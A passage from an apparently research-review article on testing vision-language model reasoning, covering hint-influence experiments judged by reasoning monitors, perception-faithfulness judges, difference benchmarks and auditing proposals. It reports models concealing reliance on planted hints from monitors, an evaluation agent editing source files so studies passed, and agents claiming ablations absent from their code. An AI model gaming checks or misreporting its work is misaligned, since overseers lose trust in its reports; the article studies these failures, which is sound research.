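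| Instruct | Image only | 146 of 283 | 47 of 153 | 0.21 |
| Thinking | Full text and diagram | 185 of 309 | 5 of 127 | 0.56 |
| Thinking | Image only | 162 of 328 | 16 of 108 | 0.35 |

Reasoning helped both versions less when they had to read everything from the image. Sánchez Villegas and colleagues write that instruction-tuned models gain more as problems become more visual, but the counts for this model show the reverse.

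The two versions also differ in when they commit to an answer. Before reasoning, the Thinking version was right on 29% of the full-text problems and 25% of the image-only ones, about what guessing among four options would give. When the team let it reason freely, its correct answers typically settled at the sixth step and its wrong ones at the first, so it committed early mainly when it was wrong. The Instruct version typically had its correct answers before the first step, so its written reasoning contributed little to them.

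### Planting a misleading cue

To find out whether the text reveals what a model relied on, the same team planted cues whose influence it could measure. It used the image-only problems, so that any text suggesting an answer was a distraction, and added one of four kinds of hint for a wrong option:

- a Stanford professor has indicated the answer
- the user thinks this is the answer
- a debugging message contains the answer as a "reward estimate"
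- the model has bribed a staff member to reveal the answer

Each model answered every problem ten times with the hint and ten times without it. The team kept only problems the model usually solved without the hint. If a model picks the hinted option in one of ten answers without the hint and six of ten with it, the hint's effect is 0.5.

All the hints except the debugging message consistently shifted answers towards the wrong option, and the professor's hint had more influence than the user's. The models therefore followed the text even though the image contained everything they needed to answer.

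Another VLM, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct, then monitored the reasoning. In one task, it was shown the hint and had to decide whether the hint had influenced the answer. In the other, it was not told about any hint and had to decide whether the reasoning was grounded in the image. The score is essentially the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags times the share of uninfluenced answers that it clears. A monitor that flags 80% of influenced answers and clears 70% of uninfluenced ones scores 0.56, while one that decides by coin toss scores 0.25.

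The results depended on the type of model. The two instruction-tuned models, both from the Qwen2.5-VL series, mentioned the hints less often, so the monitor that looked for mentions of the hints did worse on them. The monitor that looked for visual grounding did better, because their short reasoning often contained visible inconsistencies. The pattern was reversed for the two Qwen3-VL-Thinking models. They mentioned the hints more, but their long discussions of the diagram often led the second monitor to classify them as having relied on the image.

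In one example, Qwen2.5-VL-7B calculated an angle of 55°, noted that this wasn't among the options and chose the hinted 90° without explanation. The first monitor found no mention of the hint and classified it as ignored, while the second detected that the answer didn't follow from the calculation. In another, Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking correctly calculated a length of $2\sqrt{3}$, option D, and then wrote that it would answer C because the professor had said so. The first monitor detected the hint's influence, but the second classified the answer as visually grounded.

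Sánchez Villegas and colleagues conclude that longer reasoning can obscure a model's reliance on text. In the second example, though, the monitor misread reasoning that concealed nothing, and reported the final answer as D when it was C. Li and colleagues want researchers to distinguish such monitor errors from problems with the reasoning itself. The difficulty isn't limited to one monitor. InternVL3-38B was worse than the original monitor at judging visual grounding for every model tested, and GPT-5.4-mini did about as well as the original in a smaller check.

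The good results for the second monitor on instruction-tuned models also need a control. Every hint pointed to a wrong answer on a problem the model could usually solve, so answers influenced by the hints were mostly wrong and the others mostly right. A monitor that flagged any faulty calculation would therefore appear to detect reliance on text. Adding hints that point to the correct answer would distinguish detecting reliance on text from detecting faulty calculations. The comparison between types of training is also uncertain, because the instruction-tuned and reasoning-trained models came from different generations of Qwen.

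The format of the prompt can also change a model's written reasoning. When the team removed the standard chat formatting, the instruction-tuned models referred to the hints more openly. The team suggests that safety training discourages models from mentioning hints, and that the unusual format weakens this effect. If so, when a model doesn't mention a hint, its training may be part of the reason.

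Moving a hint into the image made little difference in most cases. The debugging message was an exception. It influenced most models in fewer than 10% of cases as text but had a measurable effect when placed in the image. "Relied on the image" is therefore too broad a category for a monitor, since it includes cases where a model reads an answer printed beside a diagram without using the diagram itself.

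### Checking each description against the image

Another approach is to check the reasoning sentence by sentence. Uppaal, Htut and colleagues (2025), in *Journey Before Destination*, divide each chain into perception steps, which describe the image, and reasoning steps, which draw conclusions. "The bar for May reaches 30" is a perception step, and "so sales doubled since April" is a reasoning step. Claude Sonnet 4 acts as the judge. It first describes the image for itself, then classifies every step and marks each perception step as faithful or unfaithful to the picture. The score is the unfaithful perception rate:

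$$\text{UPR} = \frac{\text{unfaithful perception steps}}{\text{all perception steps}}.$$

Here "faithful" means that a description is accurate. A model can describe a picture accurately and still take its answer from a hint, so a UPR of zero wouldn't show that the chain reflects how the model reached its answer. UPR measures only whether the descriptions are accurate, which final accuracy doesn't show, because some chains reach the right answer through invented details and others describe the image correctly but reason badly.

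To validate the judge, two of the researchers labelled 300 chains from ThinkLite-VL, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The chains had 5.7 steps on average, of which about 3.3 were perception steps and 0.6 were unfaithful. The team compared the judge's counts with the human ones using an intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and falls as the counts differ. The correlation was 0.93 for the number of perception steps and 0.69 for the number of unfaithful ones. On the science questions, the correlation for unfaithful steps was 0.56, below the 0.6 that the team considers acceptable.

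These correlations compare the number of errors counted in each chain. If a person marks only step 2 as unfaithful and the judge marks only step 5, the comparison treats them as agreeing because each counted one error. The validation therefore supports using the judge to estimate how many errors a set of chains contains. It is much weaker evidence that the judge picks out the right steps, which matters more for a method that rewrites those steps. Independent annotators would also be better than members of the team.

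### Comparing two nearly identical pictures

A model used as a judge may share the language priors of the model it checks, and accept a claim that there is a fork beside a plate because forks are common there. In *SPD-Faith Bench*, Lv, Feng and colleagues (2026) reduce this problem by asking models to find the differences between two photographs. They made 3,000 pairs by recolouring, removing or moving objects. A model can't work out which chair has changed colour from knowing what kitchens usually contain. Since the researchers made the changes, they can also check every claim against a list of them.

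They asked about each pair twice: "Are the two pictures the same?" and "Are the two pictures different?" A model that answers "yes" to both contradicts itself. These are the contradiction rates for pairs with one change:

| Model | Easy (%) | Medium (%) | Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5.0 | 14.6 | 22.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 16.5 | 30.1 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 23.0 | 11.3 | 12.2 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 32.5 | 29.7 | 12.5 |

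The two smaller models contradicted themselves less on the hard pairs, but not because they compared the pictures more accurately. Qwen2.5-VL-7B said the two pictures were the same for 76.0% of the easy pairs and 90.1% of the hard ones. A model that always gave that answer would never contradict itself, so the contradiction rate needs to be reported with a measure of accuracy.

Lv and colleagues describe two kinds of failure. In "perceptual blindness", the model pays little attention to the changed area and guesses. In "perception–reasoning dissociation", it attends to the right area but describes the change wrongly, for example by reporting that an object moved when it only changed colour. They identify these failures partly from attention maps, which are weak evidence of what a model has perceived. A model may attend to a chair without extracting its colour, in which case the second failure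 is also a failure of perception.

The same objection applies to their main result for pairs with several changes. GLM-4.5V scored 92.5% for detecting changes, but only 58.3% of its specific claims matched a real change. The researchers call this gap "Seeing but Lying". However, they describe the first score as a measure of whether the model notices any difference at all, which is much easier than naming each one. A person can notice that something in a room has changed without knowing what. (Their appendix gives a different formula for this score, based on the number of changes reported, but the published results don't fit it.)

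The procedure may also lead models to report differences that don't exist. The model first states how many differences it sees, and the next prompt repeats that number as a fact and asks the model to find that many. A model that overcounts must then either report a change that isn't there or contradict the prompt. Some models also seem to have a default guess. MiniCPM-V-2.6 found 64.8% of the objects that had moved, but only 30.9% of the moves it reported were real.

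### Does repairing the text repair the process?

Uppaal and colleagues also propose a way to correct unfaithful steps:

1. The model writes its reasoning, and a detector, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, finds the first unfaithful perception step.
2. The model receives a prompt pointing out that this step is unfaithful and rewrites it, up to three times, until the detector accepts it.
3. The model continues from the rewritten step, and the process repeats until the chain is complete.

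For ThinkLite-VL, both measures improved on all three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | UPR (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MMEvalPro | 13.4 → 4.8 | 78.7 → 82.8 |
| HallusionBench | 22.0 → 7.9 | 55.3 → 64.3 |
| MMVP | 8.4 → 1.7 | 35.0 → 39.7 |

The design almost guarantees that UPR will fall. The method rewrites a step until one Claude model, the detector, accepts it, and another Claude model then scores the result. In a separate test, the detector's labels matched the scorer's almost perfectly, with an F1 of 97.8% on unfaithful steps. A judge from another company, or people who hadn't seen the detector's labels, could show whether the descriptions had become more accurate. The repair also failed on 2,217 of the 5,532 flagged steps, which were still unacceptable after three attempts, the maximum allowed. The team states that over 90% of successful corrections took no more than three attempts,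 but the limit makes this true of all of them.

The gain in accuracy suggests that the intervention changed more than the wording. It doesn't show that the model now bases its answers on the corrected description, because the model also had another chance to answer after a much stronger model flagged the errors in its reasoning. To isolate the effect of the correction, researchers could flag the same number of randomly chosen perception steps and let the model rewrite those and continue in the same way.

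With other detectors and models, the text sometimes improved while the answers got worse. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector, UPR on MMVP fell from 8.4% to 2.1%, almost as far as with Claude, but accuracy fell from 35.0% to 32.0%. With Claude as the detector, the same repair lowered the UPR of another model, OpenVLThinker, from 11.8% to 2.3%, but its accuracy fell from 50.7% to 47.7%. MMVP has only 300 questions, so each drop in accuracy is a net loss of nine answers and could be due to chance. Even so, neither result suggests that cleaner descriptions reliably lead to better answers.

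The repair proposed by Lv and colleagues, SAGE, changes the model's computation instead of asking it to rewrite its text. It increases attention to the visual tokens and scales down the feed-forward layers when their output diverges from that of the attention layers. It also runs the model on a copy of the image with the most relevant area covered, and raises the scores of words that the covered image makes less likely:

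$$z = z_{\text{full}} + 0.5 \max(0,\; z_{\text{full}} - z_{\text{covered}}).$$

This last part is a form of contrastive decoding that never lowers a word's score. On Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SAGE raised the share of claims that matched real changes from 29.5% with greedy decoding to 33.7%, and raised the score for consistency between answers to the two questions from 38.2 to 43.8. About two thirds of the claims were still wrong. Intervening on the computation could in principle make the model's process more faithful, but these results don't show that it did, because both measures assess only what the model wrote.

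### Removing the image, swapping it and altering the reasoning

Testing whether an answer depends on the written reasoning requires changing one part of the input and keeping the rest. Each of the available changes answers a different question:

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the image and keep the question | Whether the model can produce the same answer, or even the same visual description, without seeing anything | Whether it uses the image when it has one |
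| Swap the image for a similar one with a different correct answer | Whether the description and the answer both follow the picture | Whether the answer depends on the written description |
| Alter one written observation and keep the image | Whether the answer depends on that sentence | Why an answer stays the same |

Removing the image can reveal reasoning that sounds visual but doesn't depend on the image. The earlier experiments with missing images showed that models can describe pictures they never received, so phrases such as "in the image I can see" are not evidence that a model used an image.

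Swapping the photograph can change the description, the answer, or both. If the new photograph has no fork and the model writes "there is no fork" but still answers "yes", only the description reflects the change. If the answer changes but the description still says there is a fork, the description leaves out whatever changed the answer. If both change, the description may have led to the answer, or the image may have influenced each of them separately.

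Editing the reasoning can distinguish between these last two possibilities. The researcher keeps the photograph without a fork, changes "there is no fork" to "there is a fork" and makes the model answer immediately. If the model answers "yes", its answer followed the text. A "no" is harder to interpret, because the reasoning may not have affected the answer, or the model may have used the image to correct the false statement. Such a correction would be good behaviour, but it would look like unfaithfulness in a simple count of unchanged answers. A neutral edit, such as rewording the sentence without changing its meaning, shows how often answers change just because the text was edited.

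The same test would show whether the repair by Uppaal and colleagues affects the model's answers. For each corrected chain, a researcher could put the original faulty description back, keep every other step and compare the final answers. If the answers rarely changed, the correction would have improved the explanation, usually without affecting the answer. Later steps often repeat an earlier observation, so the researcher would have to change those repetitions too. Otherwise, the model could recover the corrected description from them.

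## Which checks should be passed before a finding is trusted?

Other researchers found many of the errors in the previous sections by running comparisons that the original teams could have run themselves. It helps to run the checks in a fixed order, because a later check can't make up for an earlier fault. If a fifth of the image files never loaded, running the experiment with five seeds won't correct the result, because the same images will be missing from every run.

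A hypothetical example shows how the checks fit together. A team has 600 photographs of dangerous scenes and 600 of harmless ones. It computes the average activation for each set at one of the 36 layers of a VLM's decoder, then subtracts the harmless average from the dangerous one to get a direction. The team wants to publish the claim "this direction encodes unsafe images" and to add the direction to the model's activations as a safeguard.

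### Before the run

| Check | What to record | What failure looks like | What to do then |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the claim | Association or cause; the model, layer and kind of input | A causal verb supported only by a probe | Reword the claim or add an intervention |
| Name the assumptions | What must be true for the evidence to support the claim, and a result that would contradict it | No possible result would count against the claim | Design a test that the claim could fail |
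| Fix the metric | Formula, judge and pass mark | A metric that someone chose after seeing the results | Call the result exploratory and test it on new data |
| Separate the data | The files for finding, tuning and testing | The same photograph or scene in two sets | Keep related files together and split again |

"Encodes" is a claim of association, so dangerous photographs should score higher along the direction than harmless ones. The safeguard depends on the causal claim that adding the direction makes the model treat a picture as unsafe and refuse. The team records both claims and sets a pass mark for each. The direction must separate dangerous photographs from harmless ones with an AUROC of at least 0.85, and adding it must raise refusals of harmful requests by at least 15 percentage points more than adding a random direction of the same length.

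The main assumption is that the two sets of photographs differ systematically only in danger. This is rarely true of photographs from the web, so the team plans to test the claim on pairs of photographs that show the same people and objects, with danger in only one of each pair. If the direction encodes danger, the dangerous photograph should score higher in at least 80 of 100 pairs.

The team uses 400 photographs to find the direction, 200 to choose the layer and the steering strength, and 600 for the final test. Half the photographs in each set are dangerous. Choosing the layer needs its own data because the best of many scores is partly due to luck. With 100 photographs of each kind, the best of 36 independent directions that carry no information would have an AUROC of about 0.59 on average.

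### During the run

| Check | What to record | What failure looks like | What to do then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify image files and preprocessing | A hash of each file (a code that exposes identical files), failed loads, and a sample of pictures as the model receives them | Duplicates, placeholders or black frames | Replace the files and split the data again |
| Count visual tokens | Tokens per image in each group | The groups differ | Give all images the same size and start again |
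| Confirm that the model can do the task | Accuracy with the image, without it, and from guessing | Accuracy near chance | Change the task or the model before interpreting its activations |
| Confirm the intervention | The change in activations at the intended place and elsewhere; the output at strength zero | No change, a change in the wrong place, or a different output at strength zero | Correct the code and discard the results |

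The hashes show that 22 of the dangerous "photographs" are copies of the same grey notice, which a website returned in place of deleted pictures. If they had stayed in the data, the direction would have linked the grey notice with danger. The team replaces them and draws the three sets again.

Next, the team counts visual tokens. The model makes one token from each 32 × 32 block of pixels. Most of the dangerous photographs measure 1,024 × 768 pixels and become 768 tokens, while most of the harmless ones measure 512 × 384 and become 192. On the tuning set, token count alone has an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.97 for the direction. After the team reduces every photograph to 512 × 384 and recomputes the direction, its AUROC is 0.93, so image size probably accounted for part of the earlier score.

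When the team asks the model whether each tuning photograph shows a dangerous scene, it answers correctly 92% of the time with the photograph and 51% without it. This shows that the model can do the task and that the wording of the question doesn't reveal the answers.

To test the safeguard, the team adds a vector of length 8 to the last token's activation at layer 18 and logs the resulting shift. The shift is exactly 8 in the intended direction while the model produces the first word of its answer, but 0 from the second word onwards, because the code changes only the pass over the prompt. The refusal rate might not have revealed this bug, since many refusals are recognisable from the first word. The team corrects the code and confirms that adding a vector of length zero reproduces the original answers word for word.

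### After the run

| Check | What to record | What failure looks like | What to do then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat | Separate results for new seeds, new samples and harmless changes of input | A spread as large as the effect | Add data or report only what recurs |
| Apply placebo controls | The effect of random directions of matched size, and of pairs that differ only in the content in question | The placebo works as well, or the effect survives without the content | Narrow the claim to what the effect follows |
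| Apply a positive control | The smallest planted effect that the test detects | The test misses the planted effect | Treat a negative result as uninformative |
| Measure side effects | Benign refusals and accuracy on other tasks | Losses on harmless inputs | Lower the strength or abandon the intervention |
| Test new data and models | Results for each dataset and model | Success only on the original ones | Name those limits in the claim |

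The claim easily passes the repeatability check. The team draws 400 of the 600 photographs outside the test set five times and finds a direction from each draw. On the test set, these directions have AUROCs between 0.92 and 0.94, and the choice of test photographs adds an uncertainty of about ±0.02. Slight changes in brightness and shifts of a few pixels change the score by less than 0.01.

Steering also passes the comparison against random directions. On 200 harmful requests with photographs, adding the direction raises the refusal rate from 38% to 74%. Adding a random direction of the same length raises it to 41%, averaged over ten such directions.

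The claim then fails the specificity check. In each of 100 staged pairs of photographs, the same person holds the same knife in the same kitchen, chopping onions in one and threatening someone in the other. The threatening photograph scores higher in only 54 pairs, with a 95% interval of 44 to 64.

As a positive control, the team shifts the activation for each threatening photograph along the direction by half a standard deviation of the differences between pairs. The threatening photograph then scores higher in 73 pairs, so the test can detect a moderate effect. When asked, the model also recognises the threat in 94 of the photographs, which rules out the possibility that it couldn't see the difference.

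To find out what the direction responds to, the team takes 100 harmless kitchen photographs and edits out the knife. The version with the knife scores higher in 91 pairs. The test set explains the original success, since 255 of its 300 dangerous photographs show a knife or a gun. The AUROC for those against the harmless photographs is 0.98, while for the other 45, which show fires, floods and drugs, it is 0.65. The weighted average gives the original result:

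$$\frac{255}{300} \times 0.98 + \frac{45}{300} \times 0.65 \approx 0.93.$$

The side effects fit this explanation. Adding the direction raises refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 9% with ordinary photographs, but from 5% to 48% with photographs of people cooking with knives. On a new collection, the direction distinguishes pictures that contain weapons from those that don't (AUROC 0.91). In a second VLM, a newly computed direction also does this (AUROC 0.89), but adding it raises refusals no more than adding a random direction does.

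The team can therefore claim that the direction separates pictures with a knife or gun from pictures without one at layer 18 of the first model, for photographs of 512 × 384 pixels. It can also claim that adding the direction increases refusals, including refusals of harmless requests, more than adding a random vector does. The result for fires, floods and drugs doesn't rule out a weak response to danger in general, but checking for one would need a larger test.

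### When part of the system changes

The checks apply to one combination of weights, preprocessing, serving software and judge. If any of these changes, the team should run a fixed set of inputs through the old and new versions and compare token counts, scores and answers. When only the judge changes, relabelling the stored answers with both judges is enough.

A single summary score can hide a change in a detector's error rate. Suppose the team uses its direction as a weapon detector, with a threshold that flags 5% of pictures without weapons. A new version of the image software resizes pictures slightly differently, which raises every score by 0.56 standard deviations. The AUROC stays the same because the ranking hasn't changed. But if the scores follow a normal distribution, the detector now flags 14% of pictures without weapons, so the comparison should include the true and false positive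 rates at the threshold in use.

### Matching the checks to the claim

Not every result needs to pass all of these checks. An exploratory observation only has to justify another experiment. A published mechanism has to be reliable enough for other people to build on, and a deployed safeguard has to keep working with users its developers never meet. The last column of the table shows which checks address documented failures and which ones researchers only recommend.

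| Check | Exploratory observation | Published mechanism | Deployed safeguard | Backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State claim and assumptions | Claim only | Yes | Yes | Recommended only |
| Fix metric in advance | No | Yes | Yes | Documented: two scores for the same patching test gave opposite impressions |
| Separate data | Yes | Yes | Yes | Documented: a safety probe fell from 91.3% to 33.4% on new groups |
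| Verify images | Yes | Yes | Yes | Documented: models described images they never received |
| Count visual tokens | Yes | Yes | Yes | Documented: enlarging a blank image raised refusals |
| Confirm ability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Documented: a probe succeeded in a model that mostly failed the task |
| Confirm intervention | If there is one | If there is one | Yes | Documented in research by AI agents: reported ablations were missing from the code |
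| Repeat | Once | Yes | Yes | Documented: circuits changed with data and settings |
| Placebo controls | No | Yes | Yes | Documented: a constant beat contrastive decoding, and detectors worked on a grey image |
| Positive control | No | For negative results | For negative results | Recommended only |
| Side effects | No | If it intervenes | Yes | Documented: a steered model lost 12.6 points on university-level questions |
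| New data and models | No | New data at least | The exact system in use | Documented: a detector that did well in one VLM came last in another |
| Repeat after changes | No | No | Yes | Documented for judges; mostly recommended for serving software |

A check marked "recommended only" can still be useful. Positive controls are standard in laboratory science, and one strengthened the case against contrastive decoding, but none of the studies here shows a team reaching a false conclusion because it left one out. For serving software, the only direct comparison between two hosts found refusal rates within 3 points of each other.

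A safeguard can work even if its explanation is wrong, so a developer who claims only that a filter blocks more attacks at the same benign refusal rate could skip the specificity test. In the invented case, though, that test predicts where the safeguard will fail. A direction that responds to knives will do little about pictures of drugs and will lead the model to refuse harmless requests about cooking.

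### Proposals for shared standards

Individual teams can adopt these checks on their own, but readers can compare studies only if authors report the same things. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, propose a five-part disclosure protocol for papers on the internal mechanisms of neural networks:

1. The abstract states whether the paper claims a cause or an association.
2. If it claims a cause, the abstract names the strategy that supports the claim, such as activation patching.
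3. A numbered section lists the assumptions, with the reasons and evidence for each.
4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the conclusion would change without it, or state what finding would count against it.
5. The authors discuss what happens to their conclusions if key assumptions fail.

This approach is borrowed from econometrics, where researchers state the conditions under which their data can reveal a cause, which they call identification. Lin and Liu argue that interpretability researchers often report a validation score instead. In activation patching, a large effect shows that the patch changed the output. To conclude that the patched components are the mechanism, researchers must also assume that these components account for all the causal routes, that the patch didn't activate a route the model normally leaves unused, and that the metric captures the behaviour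 in question. The invented team had the same problem, because the rise in refusals from 38% to 74% showed that the direction affected refusals but not that danger was the reason.

To show the need for the protocol, one coder examined ten papers. None had a section on such assumptions, and eight fully or partly substituted a validation score for them. Two coders then assessed 30 papers and also found no such section. They counted 19 or 26 papers that substituted a score, depending on how their disagreements were settled. But these two coders read only titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section in the main text wouldn't appear, so the count of zero was almost guaranteed. They also agreed only weakly on how far papers disclosed assumptions (kappa 0.26). The ten-paper audit is better evidence of a gap, though it is small and its papers were hand-picked. Neither audit tests whether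 disclosure leads to fewer false findings.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that findings should still be checked after publication. They cite two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of how neural networks learn an abstract form of multiplication. A third paper found that both were partly right but that their methods made the results incomparable. Lan and colleagues propose an online platform for replications, negative results and criticisms too small for a paper of their own. Researchers would turn recurring lessons into guidelines and revise them as evidence accumulates. Another tool would record the assumptions and experiments each claim depends on, and warn everyone following the claim if one of them proved false.

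They also describe an audit of an imagined study of a model that spots signs of a heart attack in short patient descriptions. The auditors first define the behaviour and specify the model version, seeds, hardware, code and test set. They then read the original prompts alongside the corrupted ones, in which other realistic symptoms replace the key ones. The corruption must reduce the number of correct "urgent" labels while keeping the text fluent, because restoring an activation shows little if the corruption changed nothing or produced nonsense. For images, auditors would similarly look at the damaged photographs and measure the model's accuracy on them before patching anything.

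The evaluation protocol in *Understanding AI from the Inside* specifies what to measure. Three of its researchers also worked on the call for auditing, so the two proposals aren't independent. It has five dimensions:

- Attribution faithfulness: whether the importance scores that a method assigns match the effects of actual interventions.
- Completeness: how much of the behaviour the identified components account for.
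- Stability: whether findings hold across seeds, settings and paraphrases.
- Causal validity: whether the components are necessary, sufficient and specific.
- Human interpretability: whether people predict or repair the model's behaviour better with the explanation than without it.

Researchers define the scope, choose baselines such as random directions, and apply the method with varied seeds and settings. They then evaluate all five dimensions and report the result for each, including failures. To test necessity and sufficiency, they compare the chosen components with random sets of the same size.

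Some of the formulas need care. If $s(B)$ is the average effect of an intervention on behaviour $B$, the protocol defines

$$\text{specificity} = \frac{|s(B)|}{\sum_{B'} |s(B')|},$$

where the sum covers the target behaviour and a set of control behaviours. The invented safeguard raised refusals by 36 points on harmful requests, 7 on harmless requests with ordinary photographs and 43 on those with cooking photographs. Its specificity is 36/86, or 0.42. Without the cooking photographs it would be 36/43, or 0.84. The score therefore depends on whether someone thought to include the control that mattered.

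Necessity is 1 minus the ratio of performance without the components to performance with them. If removing them lowers accuracy on yes/no questions from 90% to 50%, the model does no better than chance, yet the formula gives only $1 - 0.5/0.9 = 0.44$. Subtracting the chance level from both figures first would give 1.

### Cost, timing and box-ticking

*Understanding AI from the Inside* acknowledges that evaluating all five dimensions may take too many resources for large studies, and that tests with people are slow and subjective. It argues that systematic evaluation still gives more reliable evidence than an arbitrary choice of metrics. Matching the checks to the claim and running the most decisive test early both reduce the resources needed. The test with staged pairs, which refuted the invented claim, required 200 passes through the model, while testing ten random steering directions required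 2,000 complete answers. Staging the photographs would probably take more work than running either test.

Others object that the field is too young for standards and that rules could discourage new methods. Lin and Liu answer that they impose no statistical method and ask authors only to state what their interventions already assume. Lan and colleagues want minimal guidelines that anyone can challenge, and say nobody should rely on an auditing system before it has been shown to work in practice. These replies are convincing for disclosure but less so for pass marks, which may have no theoretical basis, as acknowledged in the five-dimension protocol. The invented team's pass mark of 80 pairs out of 100 was also a judgement, and it was useful because the team fixed it beforehand.

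Lan and colleagues argue that someone still has to define "works" and test whether the benchmark resembles real use, in reply to the objection that if steering works, it may not matter why. The earlier experiment with a random vector supports them. The vector lowered a model's unsafe score by a third, so it would have looked like a safety method if judged by that score alone.

Checklists can also become a formality. Authors could paste in standard assumptions, and readers could mistake a completed form for proof. Lin and Liu want reviewers to distinguish substantive assumptions and tests from perfunctory ones, while Lan and colleagues treat their guidelines as one part of a wider assessment. Both responses rely on reviewers having enough time to check what the form claims, and reviewers often can't even run a paper's code.

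### Automated checks of code and data

*The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, a system that runs on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It inspects a study's plan, code, data and report, and answers 23 pass/fail questions on whether the conclusions match the evidence, whether the code runs and reproduces the results, and whether the findings hold for new data or models.

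The team tested the system on 30 research outputs about mechanisms in neural networks. AI agents produced 20 of them, ten by replicating known results and ten by investigating open questions. The other ten were code repositories by human researchers. One human expert reviewed each output with the same checklist. The system agreed with the experts on 81% to 89% of judgements, depending on the category. It found 67 of the 87 problems that the experts reported, and 51 that they didn't. When it couldn't see or run the code, agreement fell to about 45% on average.

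Some of the problems would be hard to find by reading a report. One agent-written study gave a correlation of 0.66 for its circuit, but the rerun gave 0.72 because the original code had used only the first 20 examples, and the human reviewer found nothing wrong. Another study concluded that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. In a third, removing the supposedly important circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing random components. In the talk *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, team member Chenhao Tan describes agents that claimed to have run ablations absent from their code, and a "validation" that only checked whether a component was on a list.

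The human reviewers caught errors that required more context. In one study, a neuron's score of +0.13 came from a single translation task, but the report presented it as support across the whole task. People took 2.2 hours per review on average. The system usually took less than 30 minutes for agent-written studies and about an hour for human-written ones.

The 51 extra problems aren't all established errors. Some reflect different readings of the checklist, such as whether repeated blocks of code count as redundant. Bai and colleagues also ran the system three times and recorded a failure if any run reported one, which makes failures more likely to be recorded. If each run independently failed a sound item 5% of the time, three runs would fail it $1 - 0.95^3$, or 14%, of the time. The experts rated the system's judgements above 4.7 out of 5, but they also co-wrote the study. Having a second,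 independent person review each output would show how often reviewers disagree and how many of the extra problems are real.

The checker can also interfere with what it is checking. Early versions sometimes edited source files to make a study pass, despite instructions not to. Bai and colleagues restricted access to the files and monitored changes, and they report that stricter prompts nearly eliminated the problem. The system still sometimes ran selected functions instead of the full code, altered code it was supposed to copy, or gave a favourable verdict when the evidence was ambiguous. Tan says the team doesn't know how to evaluate such an evaluator, and even human reviewers disagree about what it means for a finding to generalise. A positive control would be a partial test: plant known errors in sound studies and count how many the system finds.

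*Mechanist* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments and checks the results. Its verification agent examines the data and metrics, traces reported numbers to completed experiments, and tests whether supported conclusions still hold when the method, dataset or model changes. In one case study, the system steered a DNA-generating model towards sequences that encode proteins with more helical structure. The predicted helical content rose from 43.8% to 56.6%, while steering a random feature gave 43.2%. Stronger steering raised the figure further but produced fewer valid sequences, so the system kept the steering below that strength.

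In a test of reliability, Mechanist, Claude Code and an earlier system called AI Scientist received the central claims of 16 interpretability papers and had to design and run their own tests without seeing the papers or their code. Three human experts and two AI judges scored the 48 attempts on data use, design, execution and analysis. The experts gave Mechanist between 83.3% and 92.2% on the four measures, roughly 9 to 13 points more than Claude Code. The AI judges also ranked Mechanist first, but by smaller margins.

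Wang and colleagues suggest that the experts were more sensitive to subtle mistakes. If the experts knew which system had produced each attempt, their expectations could also have widened the gap. The comparison measures how well Mechanist conducts research, not how many errors its verification agent catches. The team recommends keeping people involved as a safeguard, although Mechanist can run without them.

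An inconsistency in the same paper shows why that is sensible. Another case study reports that a model can pick up unsafe habits from apparently safe training text written by an unsafe "teacher" model. After this training, the student model gave unsafe answers to 48.6% of laboratory questions with images, up from 20.3%. The main text names Qwen3.5-9B as the starting model for both teacher and student, but the appendix says the teacher was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In the standard version of this experiment, both start from the same model, so the discrepancy affects what the result means. Checking the final text against a record of the exact model version used at each stage would settle which description is correct.
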